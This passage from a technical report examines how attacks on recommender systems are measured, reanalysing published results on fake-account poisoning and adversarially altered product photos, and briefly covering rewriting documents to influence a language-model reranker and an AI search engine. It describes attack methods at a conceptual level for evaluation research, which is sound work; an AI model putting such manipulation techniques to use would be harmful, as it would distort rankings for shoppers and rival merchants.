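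Mao and colleagues measured the hit rate only among the users the attacker targeted, who were either a random third of all users or one of ten clusters of users with similar histories. For WRMF, a recommender that multiplies user and item embeddings, the hit rate at 20 on Amazon books was 0.40% in the random group and 1.14% in the cluster when fake accounts equaled 0.1% of users. On the scale of the shop example, 1.14% is 0.0114. These rates may be based on very few hits. All the hit rates in the cluster comparison are multiples of 1/1,050, which would make 1.14% equal to 12 hits in 1,050 chances.

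How far a promoted item rises can depend on which item is chosen. Lam and Riedl deliberately included films with anywhere from zero to 2,654 ratings. On the user-user algorithm, less popular films were easier to push into top-40 lists, and popularity accounted for 87% of the variation in the effect. They found no such pattern on the item-item algorithm. Testing only obscure items could therefore make the user-user algorithm look more vulnerable than testing items from the whole catalogue would. Mobasher and colleagues chose 50 films whose ratings matched the overall distribution, while Fang and colleagues used randomly selected targets for their main result on Yelp data.

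Researchers must also choose whether to promote the targets one at a time or together. Targets promoted together compete for the same places in each recommendation list. If an attack promotes 22 films at once and each list holds ten, the average hit rate of the 22 cannot exceed 10/22, or about 0.45, however strong the attack is.

### The cut-off and the meaning of a hit

The best reason for choosing a particular N is that users look at about that many items. Lam and Riedl examined 137,991 searches for recommendations on MovieLens and found that the median search ended within the first 40 films, so they set N to 40. Mobasher and colleagues used 17 in one experiment because it was 1% of their catalogue, a choice based on the size of the data set rather than on how many items users view. Mao and colleagues mainly used 20, which they considered a realistic list length, but also tried 10 and 50.

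Their results show how much can depend on N. With fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, the hit rates of the promoted books on WRMF were:

| List length | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.0055% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.0117% |
| 50 | 0.0273% | 0.2458% |

The attack looks almost useless when measured over the top 10 or 20 places, but over the top 50 it reaches about one targeted user in 400. Most of the promoted books' new places were evidently between 21st and 50th, so they matter only if people scroll that far.

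On a site that displays predicted ratings, an evaluator could instead define a hit as a predicted rating of at least 4 out of 5. This is looser than the 2002 test, which required the prediction to reach the target value exactly, but it is still a weak measure of the item's place in a ranked list. A generous user may have 60 films with predictions above 4.1, so a promoted film at 4.1 would count as a hit but rank far below the top 10. For a harsh user whose other predictions are all below 3.7, a promoted film at 3.8 would top the list without counting as a hit. The threshold makes sense when users look up an item and read its predicted rating, but for a ranked list, a hit should be defined by the item's place. Yang and colleagues exclude attacks on predicted ratings because their study concerns top-N recommendations.

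### The same item with and without the attack

A hit rate under attack means little unless it is compared with the same item's hit rate, among the same users, without the attack. In Mao and colleagues' results on WRMF, an attack with 0.1% fake accounts raised the hit rate of the most popular 5% of books from 0.67% to 0.97%, and that of books between the 75th and 95th popularity percentiles from zero to 0.40%. The attack therefore added more for the less popular books (0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.30), even though the most popular books had the higher hit rate under attack.

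Comparing the promoted item with a different item that nobody attacked does not show how far the attack raised it, because the two might have had different ranks anyway. Comparing the item's rank this month with its rank last month is not enough either, because an item can rise without fake purchases, as sandals do in a shop's rankings when summer comes.

A test-time attack is simple to measure because the evaluator can run the same trained model on the original input, such as a product photo, and on the altered version. Measuring a poisoning attack requires two models, one trained with the fake records and one without, and training can produce slightly different models even from the same data.

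Mao and colleagues' results for a MovieLens data set with 6,040 users show why that variation matters. With a single fake account, the hit rate on WRMF was 6.20%, compared with 5.82% without the attack, an apparent gain of 0.38 points. But in the comparison for a slightly larger attack, the rate without any fake accounts was 5.36%. The two rates without an attack differ by more than the apparent gain, so chance could explain all of it. In a later test on Amazon books, the researchers reported the spread of their results, which were 0.74% ± 0.07 for their attack and 0.31% ± 0.03 for an earlier method. That gap is much too large for the same kind of variation to explain.

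The size of an effect also depends on whether a paper subtracts the two hit rates or divides them. In the shop example, the promoted item gained 0.300 and reached 151 times as many users. An item that went from 0.200 to 0.500 would gain as many users, but its ratio would be only 2.5. Fang and colleagues report that fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users put a randomly chosen Yelp item in the lists of 150 times as many people. That ratio fits a rise from 0.01% of users to 1.5% as well as one from 0.2% to 30%, so readers need both hit rates to tell whether the attack is a minor nuisance or reaches almost a third of users.

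## Measuring availability: what happens to ordinary items

In the example of the shop with 1,000 users, the attack added the promoted item to 300 lists, displacing one other item from each. An evaluator measures availability by comparing the ranks of such ordinary items with and without the attack. The result depends on how the attack causes harm and on whether the evaluator looks at shoppers or merchants.

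### Displacement and model damage

An ordinary item can drop out of a list through **displacement**, when the promoted item overtakes it but its own score has not changed. It can also drop out through **model damage**, when the attack changes how the model scores it. On Dana's screen, Carl's doctored photo moved Amir's and Bea's sandals down by displacement. The rival shop's junk records put boots above sandals through model damage, and Carl's fake purchases caused both kinds of loss.

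In a recommender such as VBPR, a doctored photo can affect other items only by displacing them in the ranking, because their scores stay the same. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* that an attacker promoting several items can therefore alter each photo independently, so they studied attacks on a single item.

Poisoning can harm both integrity and availability because training adjusts values that many items share. *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018) describes attacks that use fake users to try to change one user's predicted score for one item. When the attacker chose the user with the highest predicted score for that item, the attack also affected the scores of the other items at the top of that user's ranking. Some ordinary items can benefit. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*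 (2021) reports that when the target's hit rate rises, the hit rates of correlated items tend to rise too.

The rule that other items' scores stay the same fails for rankers that read several items together. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that receives a batch of documents and picks out the relevant ones. In the paper's example, the question is about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp is relevant if another passage explains that otters keep urchins in check. Without that explanation, the model might reject the urchin passage.

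To measure the effect, the researchers had the model judge the same relevant document 30 times per query, in batches of ten. The variance of its verdicts was 0.062 when the batch stayed the same, 0.103 when only the order changed, and 0.113 when the other nine documents changed as well. By subtraction, the order accounts for about 36% of the total variance and the choice of other documents for about 9%, although they call this split a heuristic. An attacker who rewrites one document might therefore change the verdicts on others in the batch without changing the model's parameters. Any resulting loss still counts as model damage here, because the other documents' scores have changed.

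### Why the hit rates always add up to N

The total harm from displacement follows from counting places. With n users, adding up the hit rates of every item in the catalogue counts each place in each list once and divides the total by n:

Σ HR@N = (1/n) × (n × N) = N

In the shop, the hit rates add up to 5 with or without the attack. The promoted item's hit rate rose by 0.300, so the combined hit rate of the other items must have fallen by 0.300, though some of them may have gained. The total stays the same under both poisoning and test-time attacks, provided that every user still gets a full list.

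An average over the whole catalogue is therefore useless for measuring availability. With 10,000 items, the average hit rate is 5/10,000 = 0.0005 whatever the attacker does. Leaving out the promoted item doesn't help much, because the average of the other 9,999 items then falls by 0.300/9,999, or 0.00003, which is just the promoted item's gain divided by the number of other items.

A useful measure has to account for what people wanted. Evaluators usually hold back an item that the user has interacted with, train the model without that interaction, and check whether the item appears in the user's list. Liu and Larson held back one such test item per user. The hit rate is the share of users whose list includes their own test item. It can fall to zero even when every list is full, just as the sandals disappeared from Dana's screen after the junk records.

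Ranks also have a fixed total, which matters when many sellers use the same trick. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested ways of rewriting web pages and product descriptions so that an AI search engine cites them earlier. Most of the methods had little effect, and the gains shrank as the researchers applied a method to more of the competing documents. They describe the contest as "congested and zero-sum".

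In a full ranking of ten products, the ranks always add up to 55, so if all ten sellers rewrite their descriptions, the average gain is zero. If three sellers gain two places each, the other seven lose six places between them. Of the four earlier benchmarks that Puerto and colleagues compare with their own, three let only one document adopt a method, so they cannot show how the gains shrink as more documents adopt it.

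### How many hits displacement can cost

If the other scores stay the same, one promoted item can push an ordinary item down by at most one place. In a top-five list, for example, a test item in third place may drop to fourth but stays on the list. A test item drops out of a user's top-N list only if it was at rank N and the promoted item newly entered that list. The number of hits lost therefore cannot exceed either the number of lists the promoted item newly entered or the number of test items that were at rank N.

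Suppose that 100 of the shop's 1,000 users have their test item in the top five without the attack, with 20 at each rank. The hit rate of the test items is then 0.100. The promoted item newly enters 300 lists, or 30% of them. If it is equally likely to enter any user's list, it pushes out the test item for about 6 of the 20 users who had it in fifth place, and the hit rate falls to about 0.094.

Now suppose five promoted items fill the same 300 lists completely. Any test item in those lists drops out, whatever its rank. About 30 of the 100 hits disappear, and the hit rate falls to 0.070.

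| Promoted items in each of the 300 lists | Ranks from which a test item drops out | Expected hits lost | Hit rate of test items | Most hits that could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.094 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 12 | 0.088 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 30 | 0.070 | 100 |

The expected losses assume that the rank of a user's test item is independent of whether the promoted items enter that user's list. Real attacks may violate this assumption. For example, a promoted sandal will probably enter sandal buyers' lists more often than other users' lists. If the recommender already predicts those buyers well, their test items will tend to rank near the top, where five promoted items can push them off the list but one can't. The true loss could be anything from zero to the figure in the last column.

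The one-place limit applies to Liu and Larson's availability results because they promoted one item at a time. In each comparison, both rankings contained the new item, with its photo unaltered in one and altered in the other. They noted that studying several adversarial items at once would be important.

*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests a poisoning attack with one target item and with several, on a recommender that uses both text and images. The attacker controls 0.1% of users and plants altered reviews and pictures in the training data. On Amazon clothing data, a single target appeared in 72% of top-20 lists. With five targets, each appeared in 13% on average, partly because they competed with one another for places. The hit rate for the items that ordinary users wanted was almost the same, at 0.338 with one target and 0.334 with five.

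Guan and colleagues attribute this stability to the attack displacing "weak" recommendations and leaving intact what the model has learned about users' main preferences. But displacement removes items from the bottom of the list in any attack. The five targets together also took about 5 × 0.13 = 0.65 places per list, slightly fewer than the 0.72 places the single target took, so there was no reason to expect displacement to remove more hits.

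### A test that separates the two kinds of loss

An evaluator who has both full rankings can separate displacement from model damage by deleting the promoted item. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the hit rate of the test items with and without the attack. The difference is the total loss.
2. Delete the promoted item from both rankings, move everything below it up one place, and compute the two hit rates again. The difference that remains is model damage.
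3. Subtract the model damage from the total loss. The result is displacement.

Suppose someone poisons the shop's training data and the hit rate of the test items falls from 0.100 to 0.080. After the deletion, the hit rate without the attack is still 0.100, because the promoted item was in only two lists, and the hit rate with the attack rises to 0.086. Model damage therefore caused 14 of the 20 lost hits, and displacement caused the other 6. If the attack instead altered a photo in a recommender that scores items separately, the two rankings would be identical after the deletion. The model damage would then be exactly zero, and any other result would point to a mistake in the evaluation.

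The evaluator has to delete a document after scoring, not before. Deleting it before a language model reads the batch would also remove its influence on the other documents, and the test would miss that damage. A top-five list is also too short, because the evaluator needs to know which item ranked sixth.

On a platform that ranks in stages, the first stage might pass on exactly 1,000 candidates. A promoted item can then take another item's place and keep it out of the final ranking. Deleting the promoted item from that ranking won't bring the other one back, so the test would count displacement as model damage. Liu and Larson avoided this problem by adding the new item to the 1,000 candidates instead of replacing one.

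For poisoning, the remainder also includes chance differences between training runs. An evaluator can estimate these by training several models without the attack and comparing them with one another.

Even without the full rankings, the one-place limit can show that displacement doesn't explain a loss. Guan and colleagues compared their attack with older ones, including one that inserts the target at random points in the histories of the users it controls. In one set of tests on Amazon toys, the two attacks gave these results:

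| | Share of top-five lists containing the target | Hit rate of wanted items, top five | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.1452 | |
| Random insertion | 0.0004 | 0.1297 | 0.0155 |
| VENOMREC | 0.4065 | 0.1341 | 0.0111 |

Random insertion barely promoted the target but came with the larger loss. If both figures come from the same lists, displacement can explain at most 0.0004 of the 0.0155 loss.

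For VENOMREC, displacement could account for the entire loss. The published figures don't include the number of wanted items in fifth place, but it can be estimated if hits become rarer further down the list. It should then be between 0.016, a fifth of the hits in places six to ten, and 0.029, a fifth of the hits in the top five. Multiplying by 0.4065, and again assuming independence, gives an expected loss between 0.006 and 0.012.

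The loss under random insertion could come from damage to the model or from differences between training runs. Results for sports goods make the second explanation plausible. The hit rate there was 0.1797 without an attack, and ten of the eleven attacks lowered it to between 0.1647 and 0.1699. The loss was about the same whether the target reached none of the top-five lists or 8% of them, which suggests that the cause has little to do with promotion.

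### What shoppers lose and what merchants lose

The hit rate of test items, precision and recall all measure harm to users. Precision is the share of the recommended list that the user wanted, and recall is the share of the wanted items that the list contains. Wang and colleagues include both among the measures for attacks that degrade a whole system, separately from the measures for target items. When each user has only one test item, recall equals the hit rate and precision equals the hit rate divided by N, the length of the list, so neither adds information.

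Unlike the hit rate, NDCG also falls when a test item moves down within the list. In the shop, the test items start with an NDCG@5 of 0.0590. If the promoted item enters its 300 lists in fifth place, NDCG@5 falls by about 4%, to 0.0566. If it enters in first place, every test item in those lists moves down and NDCG@5 falls by about 10%, to 0.0530. The hit rate is 0.094 in both cases.

All these measures leave out most of the places that ordinary items lose to the promoted item. Of the 300 lists that the promoted item enters, about 270 belong to users whose test item was already outside the top five. The hit rate for these users is zero both before and after the attack, even though a merchant has lost a place in each of their lists.

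Harm to merchants is easier to see in their exposure, a measure from research on fair ranking. *TFROM* (2021) gives an item points for its rank in each list, as NDCG does (1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third), and adds up the points of all the items a merchant sells. Lists of the same length always have the same total points, so exposure follows a sum rule like the one for hit rates, and one merchant can gain exposure only if others lose it.

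Dana's screen shows how differently the two sides can fare:

| | No attack | Doctored photo | Junk records | Fake purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals Dana sees | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Amir's exposure | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Bea's exposure | 0.63 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carl's exposure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |

The doctored photo and the fake purchases have the same effect on the merchants' exposure, so an evaluator who measured only exposure could not tell them apart, even though Dana loses two sandals only after the fake purchases. The junk records give Bea more exposure, but it is worthless because Dana has left the shop.

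How much each side matters depends on the attack. Cohen and colleagues warn that promoting an item to the general population may show it to huge numbers of people who have no interest in it, wasting a place in each of their lists. Liu and Larson suggest that when an item attracts real clicks, the main problem may be fair competition with other items rather than its relevance to users.

Attackers have reasons to keep recommendation quality high for users. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) points out that a clear drop in quality could reveal the attack. An accurate recommender is also more useful to the attacker because it can show the target item to many users. Wang and colleagues describe another attack, PipAttack, which is designed to have little effect on overall performance. A platform therefore can't rule out an attack just because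 its hit rate is steady.

### Losses that an average hides

The 300 places that the promoted item took could have come from many merchants or from a few. If 300 different items each lose one of the ten lists they used to appear in, each loses a tenth of its appearances. If the entire loss falls on three rival sandals, each drops from 150 lists to 50 and loses two thirds of its appearances. The average ordinary item loses 0.03 appearances in both cases, and the hit rate of the test items may also be the same.

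The second pattern is plausible because the promoted item displaces items that rank just above the cut-off in the lists it enters. If those lists belong to sandal buyers, the items at risk will mostly be other sandals. An evaluator can look for this pattern by reporting the losses of close competitors separately, along with the largest loss that any merchant suffers. The evaluator needs to choose the competitors before running the attack, because anyone who picks the items with the biggest losses afterwards will find some even when comparing two unattacked models.

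An attack can also reduce a competing item's sales without removing it from the list. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025), a paper on experiments in online marketplaces, models how customers choose among the items that a search returns. In the model, making one item more attractive raises its chance of being booked and lowers the chance for every other item in the same results. A sandal that an attack moves from second to third place still counts as a hit, but it may sell less.

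Competition is another reason not to measure promotion against an item that nobody attacked. If the promoted item gains 0.300 in hit rate and a rival that started at the same rate loses 0.100, the gap between them is 0.400. That figure overstates the promoted item's gain and doesn't show the rival's loss separately.

Shops often display similar products on an item's page. According to *Fair ranking* (2022), a review of research on fairness in rankings, such displays can pass exposure on to those products. When one sandal is promoted, a rival might lose its place in the main list but gain some visitors from the promoted sandal's page. An evaluation that covers only the main list would then overstate the rival's loss.

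The period over which an evaluator adds up exposure also matters. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023) sums an item's exposure over successive rounds of recommendation. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that an item with too little exposure in one round may make up for it in the next. An established product might recover this way once an attack ends. New products have less time to wait, because past exposure influences what people want later. *Fair ranking* warns that a lack of early exposure could threaten the survival of small sellers.

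## A worked case: product images altered to climb the ranking

Liu and Larson published the hit rates of both the promoted items and the ordinary items for every attack they tested, so readers can check how much of the harm to ordinary items could be due to displacement.

### Two lists that differ in one photo

The Amazon men's clothing data cover 34,244 users and 110,636 items, and the Tradesy.com data cover 33,864 users and 326,393 items. From each data set, Liu and Larson randomly chose 1,000 items that no user had interacted with and left them out of training. The attacks promote these cold items. The ordinary items are the test items, one held back per user.

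Each user's candidate set holds 1,002 items: 1,000 from the first-stage model, the user's own ordinary item and one cold item. The second-stage model ranks the set twice, once with the cold item's original photo and once with an altered one, with everything else unchanged. In the Amazon data, repeating this for every user and every cold item gives about 34 million pairs of ranked lists for each attack on each ranker.

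Liu and Larson tested three second-stage rankers. Two of them, AlexRank and VBPR, appeared earlier. The third, DVBPR, calculates

score(u, i) = θᵤ·Φₑ(Xᵢ)

where θᵤ is the user's taste and Φₑ(Xᵢ) is the embedding of the item's photo. VBPR borrows a ready-made image-recognition network, whereas DVBPR trains its own on the shop's data. DVBPR has no term for popularity or past interactions, so the photo decides an item's entire score.

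Cold items rarely reach the top five without an attack. They did so in only 0.03% to 0.22% of the lists, whereas a random order would put any given item there in 5/1,002 of them, or about 0.5%. Ordinary items reached the top five in 1.9% to 3.4% of the lists, which is still a small number of hits. For AlexRank on the Amazon data, the whole availability score depends on about 640 users.

### What each attacker knows

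The three attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows.

The insider works for the platform or has obtained the trained model's user embeddings, and can therefore calculate how a change to the photo would affect the product's score for every user. The insider adjusts the pixels to raise the total of those scores. Liu and Larson do not consider this scenario particularly realistic, but they use it to show how bad the damage could get.

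The expert knows nothing about individual users but has the network that turns photos into embeddings. The expert also knows of one product that sells well, which Liu and Larson call the hook, and adjusts the pixels of another product's photo until its embedding is close to the hook's. The hooks were a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a gray coat on Tradesy. Many platforms use networks that anyone can download, which makes this attacker more plausible than the insider. But DVBPR's network belongs to the shop, so an outsider would find it harder to get.

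The third attacker knows only what sells well, and pastes a picture of the hook beside the product with a line of text such as "match your jeans", so the image looks like ordinary advertising. The product stays clearly visible, and a customer who buys it gets what the picture showed. Liu and Larson also describe a more natural version, a photo of a model wearing both items, but they did not test it because they would have had to make 1,000 such pictures by hand.

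Cohen and colleagues also found that knowing something about users helps an attacker. Their attack had a higher hit rate on a group of users who had one known item in their histories than on the general population.

### Both scores side by side

Each cell in the table gives two values of HR@5, first for the cold item and then for the ordinary items.

| | No attack | Insider | Expert | Pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
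| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.0011 / 0.0187 | 0.8296 / 0.0140 | 0.0036 / 0.0188 | 0.0017 / 0.0187 |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.0017 / 0.0191 | 0.2678 / 0.0190 | 0.0150 / 0.0198 | 0.0027 / 0.0198 |
| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.0010 / 0.0195 | 0.7211 / 0.0170 | 0.0646 / 0.0192 | 0.0181 / 0.0194 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.0003 / 0.0338 | 0.9399 / 0.0284 | 0.0002 / 0.0338 | 0.0000 / 0.0338 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.0022 / 0.0241 | 0.0783 / 0.0224 | 0.0048 / 0.0228 | 0.0048 / 0.0227 |
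| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.0011 / 0.0234 | 0.2711 / 0.0228 | 0.0384 / 0.0232 | 0.0005 / 0.0234 |

The insider's attack on AlexRank did the most harm by both measures. On Amazon, it raised the number of users whose lists included an average cold item from about 38 to about 28,400. For ordinary items, that number fell by a quarter, from about 640 to about 480.

AlexRank's formula suggests why it is so easy to exploit. The score is the average squared distance between the item's photo and the photos of the user's past items, with a minus sign. If x is the embedding of the item's photo, m is the average embedding of the user's items and v is their spread around that average, the score equals

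−(‖x − m‖² + v)

The insider can't change v, so the best place for x is the average of all the users' m values, the center of their tastes. A photo there matches no one perfectly, but it can outrank nearly every real product. Suppose a user's m lies 3 units from the center and a product lies 10 units from the center in a perpendicular direction. The squared distance from the user's m to the product is 3² + 10² = 109, while the squared distance to the photo at the center is 9.

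The pasting attack on DVBPR has a smaller effect but requires the attacker to know far less. On Amazon, it raised the cold item's hit rate from 0.0010 to 0.0181, or from about 34 users to about 620. The ordinary items' hit rate fell from 0.0195 to 0.0194, so an evaluator who measured only that rate would have seen almost no change.

The attacks raised the cold item's hit rate in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three failures were all on Tradesy, where the expert's attack on AlexRank and the pasting attacks on AlexRank and DVBPR lowered the hit rate. Liu and Larson attribute the failures to the choice of hook. The gray coat had the most interactions of any item in the training data, but its own hit rate was low, so resembling it could not help another item much.

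For the main results, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 255. This can leave visible noise, but Liu and Larson argue that large platforms receive too many photos to check by eye. They also tried smaller changes on 100 of the cold items. With a limit of 4, the insider's hit rate on Amazon was still 0.79 for AlexRank. For DVBPR it was only 0.0049 at that limit, rising to 0.0391 with a limit of 8 and 0.3706 with a limit of 16. Shorter embeddings, which a platform might choose to save storage, also appeared easier to attack.

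### When the score and the rank disagree

Liu and Larson also report the cold items' prediction shift. In several cases it gives a very different picture from the hit rate:

| | Prediction shift | HR@5 of the cold item |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank, insider | +16.13 | 0.0011 → 0.8296 |
| Amazon, AlexRank, expert | +15.94 | 0.0011 → 0.0036 |
| Tradesy, VBPR, insider | −0.79 | 0.0022 → 0.0783 |
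| Tradesy, VBPR, expert | +1.60 | 0.0022 → 0.0048 |
| Tradesy, DVBPR, pasting | +1.19 | 0.0011 → 0.0005 |

The two attacks on AlexRank have almost the same average prediction shift, yet one put the item in 83% of lists and the other in 0.4%. Photos that started very far from everyone's taste may account for much of that average. Making such a photo more typical raises its score by many points, even if it stays well short of the top five.

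On Tradesy, the insider's attack on VBPR lowered the average score but multiplied the hit rate by 35. This can happen if the score rises steeply for a few users and falls a little for the rest. For example, a rise of 5 for 8% of users and a fall of 1.3 for the other 92% average out to a fall of about 0.8. Only the 8% matter to the seller, because the item was already far outside the top five for most of the others.

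The negative shift is still odd, because the insider's attack on VBPR is supposed to maximize the sum of the scores over all users, which is the average multiplied by the number of users. The attack therefore lowered the quantity it was designed to raise. Liu and Larson point out that a seller benefits from rank and not from score, but they do not explain the drop.

The measures diverged in the opposite direction for the pasting attack on DVBPR. The cold items' average score rose by 1.19, but they lost about half of their few places in the top five. The attack would have looked successful if judged by prediction shift alone.

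### Fooling the classifier instead of the ranker

Earlier research on altered photos in recommenders concentrated on image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "jersey" or "suit". TAaMR, an attack that Di Noia and colleagues published in 2020, alters a photo so that a classifier puts it in a popular class. Liu and Larson tested it on the same rankers. The most popular class was jerseys and T-shirts on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. This attacker needs interaction data from inside the platform to find the popular class, as the insider does, and an image-recognition network, as the expert does.

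They made the altered photos with two standard methods, FGSM, which changes the photo in a single step, and PGD, which takes many small steps. The table shows the change in the cold item's HR@5 for each:

| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | −0.0010 | +0.0100 |
| Amazon, VBPR | +0.0014 | −0.0011 |
| Amazon, DVBPR | +0.0070 | −0.0005 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | −0.0002 | +0.0019 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | +0.0183 | −0.0014 |
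| Tradesy, DVBPR | −0.0008 | −0.0004 |

The item rose in only five of the twelve cases. The largest gain, 0.0183, is close to the best result of the pasting attack (0.0171) and far below the insider's smallest gain (0.0761). Liu and Larson conclude that TAaMR is about as harmful as pasting, even though it requires much more knowledge.

Changing the class of a product's image does not reliably raise the product's rank, because a photo that has only just crossed the boundary into "suit" may still be far from the suits that people buy. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, add that the method may not help a seller whose product already belongs to the popular class, such as someone promoting one shoe among other shoes.

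### Which losses displacement can explain

All three rankers score each item separately, so every change in the ordinary items' hit rate should come from displacement, which can push an item down by at most one place for each promoted item.

Each cell in the next table gives the reported change, followed by the expected change in brackets. The expected change is the rise in the cold item's hit rate multiplied by a fifth of the ordinary items' hit rate without an attack. This assumes that the ordinary items' hits are spread evenly over the five places and that the promoted item is equally likely to enter any user's list. The comparison is this report's own, based on hit rates published by Liu and Larson.

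| | Insider | Expert | Pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | −0.0047 (−0.0031) | +0.0001 (0.0000) | 0.0000 (0.0000) |
| Amazon, VBPR | −0.0001 (−0.0010) | +0.0007 (−0.0001) | +0.0007 (0.0000) |
| Amazon, DVBPR | −0.0025 (−0.0028) | −0.0003 (−0.0002) | −0.0001 (−0.0001) |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | −0.0054 (−0.0064) | 0.0000 (0.0000) | 0.0000 (0.0000) |
| Tradesy, VBPR | −0.0017 (−0.0004) | −0.0013 (0.0000) | −0.0014 (0.0000) |
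| Tradesy, DVBPR | −0.0006 (−0.0013) | −0.0002 (−0.0002) | 0.0000 (0.0000) |

The DVBPR results fit displacement well. The one clear gap is for the insider on Tradesy, where the loss was smaller than expected, perhaps because the promoted item mostly entered lists where the ordinary item was not in fifth place. Most of the AlexRank results also fit.

The VBPR results are harder to explain. On Amazon, the ordinary items' hit rate rose from 0.0191 to 0.0198 under both the expert and the pasting attacks, a gain of about 24 users. Displacement can raise the hit rate only when the altered photo pushes the cold item out of a list and an ordinary item moves up from sixth place. But the unaltered cold item appeared in the lists of only about 58 users on average. The ordinary item would have to be in sixth place in at least 24 of those 58 lists, although it holds any given place in the top five for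 only about one user in 260. The one-place limit doesn't strictly rule this out, but it is extremely unlikely.

On Tradesy, the expert's attack put the cold item in 0.48% of the lists, and the ordinary items' hit rate fell by 0.13 percentage points. That drop is too large to come only from the cold item pushing ordinary items off the lists, because the ordinary item would need to have been in fifth place in more than a quarter of the lists the cold item entered.

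A simpler explanation is that the VBPR hit rates without an attack are not comparable with the rest, perhaps because they came from a different training run. If the true figures were about 0.0198 for Amazon and 0.0228 for Tradesy, the expert and pasting attacks would cause almost no loss, as expected. The insider's losses would be 0.0008 and 0.0004, close to the expected 0.0011 and 0.0003. Liu (2025) reprints the same hit rates in a chapter of the thesis *Perspectives on Adversarial Machine Learning in Intelligent Information Systems* and does not explain the rise.

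Liu and Larson mark the rise to 0.0198 as statistically significant. A significance test can show that two sets of results differ without showing that the attack caused the difference. A mismatch between training runs could also produce a significant difference.

One result from the TAaMR comparison exceeds the limit. For DVBPR on Amazon, the ordinary items' hit rate rose by 0.0016 with both FGSM and PGD. The unaltered cold item was in only 0.0010 of the lists, so removing it from all of them could not have made room for that many hits. Something other than displacement must have changed between the two measurements.

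The largest loss in the experiment, a 25% drop in the Amazon items' hits under the insider's attack on AlexRank, also deserves some caution. One promoted item can remove only the hits in fifth place, which holds at most 20% of them if hits become rarer further down the list, as they usually do. The reported loss is possible only if fifth place held more than 20% of the hits, and the published results do not break the hits down by place.

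### Does integrity suffer more than availability?

Liu and Larson conclude that their attacks generally damage integrity more than availability. The hit rates support this for a single cheating seller, but the experiment's design makes any other conclusion hard to reach.

The score for a cold item that starts at 0.0011 can rise by almost 1.0, whereas the score for ordinary items, which starts at 0.0187, can fall by at most 0.0187. The possible loss is smaller still with one promoted item, because it moves other items down by at most one place and so can remove only the hits in fifth place. Even an attack that put its item at the top of every list would therefore change the two scores by very different amounts.

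The availability score also misses most of what other sellers lose. With AlexRank on Amazon, the insider's item displaced another product in about 28,370 lists, but the score counts only about 160 of those losses.

An attack that barely affects ordinary items when one seller uses it could crowd them out of many lists if it became common practice. With DVBPR on Amazon, a pasted picture gives a cold item a hit rate of 0.0181 when it competes alone. By a rough calculation, if all 1,000 cold items used pasted pictures and entered every candidate set together, an average of 1,000 × 0.0181 = 18 of them per user would outscore the item that would otherwise be fifth. With the original photos, the average would be one. These 18 would not be spread evenly over users, and a real platform would not admit so many new items at once.

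### Whether later image attacks kept the second score

Chen and colleagues did report a second measure, NDCG for the items users wanted, alongside the exposure rate (a form of hit rate) for the promoted items. Their attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to make altered photos look more natural. As the hook for each product, it chooses a popular item that resembles that product, instead of using the same hook for all of them. They tested the attack on VBPR, on DVBPR and on AMR, a variant of VBPR trained to withstand small disturbances. They also retested Liu and Larson's attack with a popular item as the hook.

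The table shows the relative changes on Amazon Beauty, a data set with 8,787 users and 1,480 items. For the NDCG figures, Chen and colleagues altered the photos of 112 unpopular items at once.

| | Diffusion attack: exposure, top five | Diffusion attack: NDCG@5 | Liu and Larson's attack: exposure, top five | Liu and Larson's attack: NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | +56.8% | −2.9% | −4.2% | −1.3% |
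| DVBPR | +11.8% | −2.9% | 0% | −1.6% |
| AMR | +2.2% | −3.9% | −5.5% | −1.9% |

Chen and colleagues' own attack lowered NDCG, and its success in promoting items can't be the whole reason. The loss was largest for AMR, where the attack promoted its items the least, and the older attack lowered NDCG without raising exposure in the top five. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall under their attack to its success, since the promoted items take places from others, and they suggest that a live system might not be affected in the same way.

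The choice of test items may also explain the losses. Chen and colleagues calculated NDCG over all the test data, which may include the 112 promoted items. If a user's held-back item is one of them, altering its photo can push it down that user's list, and the loss then counts as harm to ordinary items. Each promoted item had fewer than 20 interactions, so together they account for at most 3.4% of the data, but the losses are also small, at 1.3% to 3.9%. Excluding the promoted items from the test data would show whether they explain the losses.

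On a second data set, Amazon Baby, the researchers altered only six photos, and NDCG stayed the same to four decimal places. The difference fits Liu and Larson's warning that the number of adversarial items matters.

Other work has concentrated on promotion. In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the attacker's goal as a high hit rate for the promoted items minus a penalty for visible changes to their photos. That goal neither rewards nor penalizes harm to ordinary items, and they summarize their results in terms of exposure and stealth.

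Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, studied new videos on short-video platforms. They measured recommendation quality as well as promotion, but used the quality measure to compare ranking systems. Their main results do not show how much quality each system loses when attacked, so they include no availability score in the sense used here.

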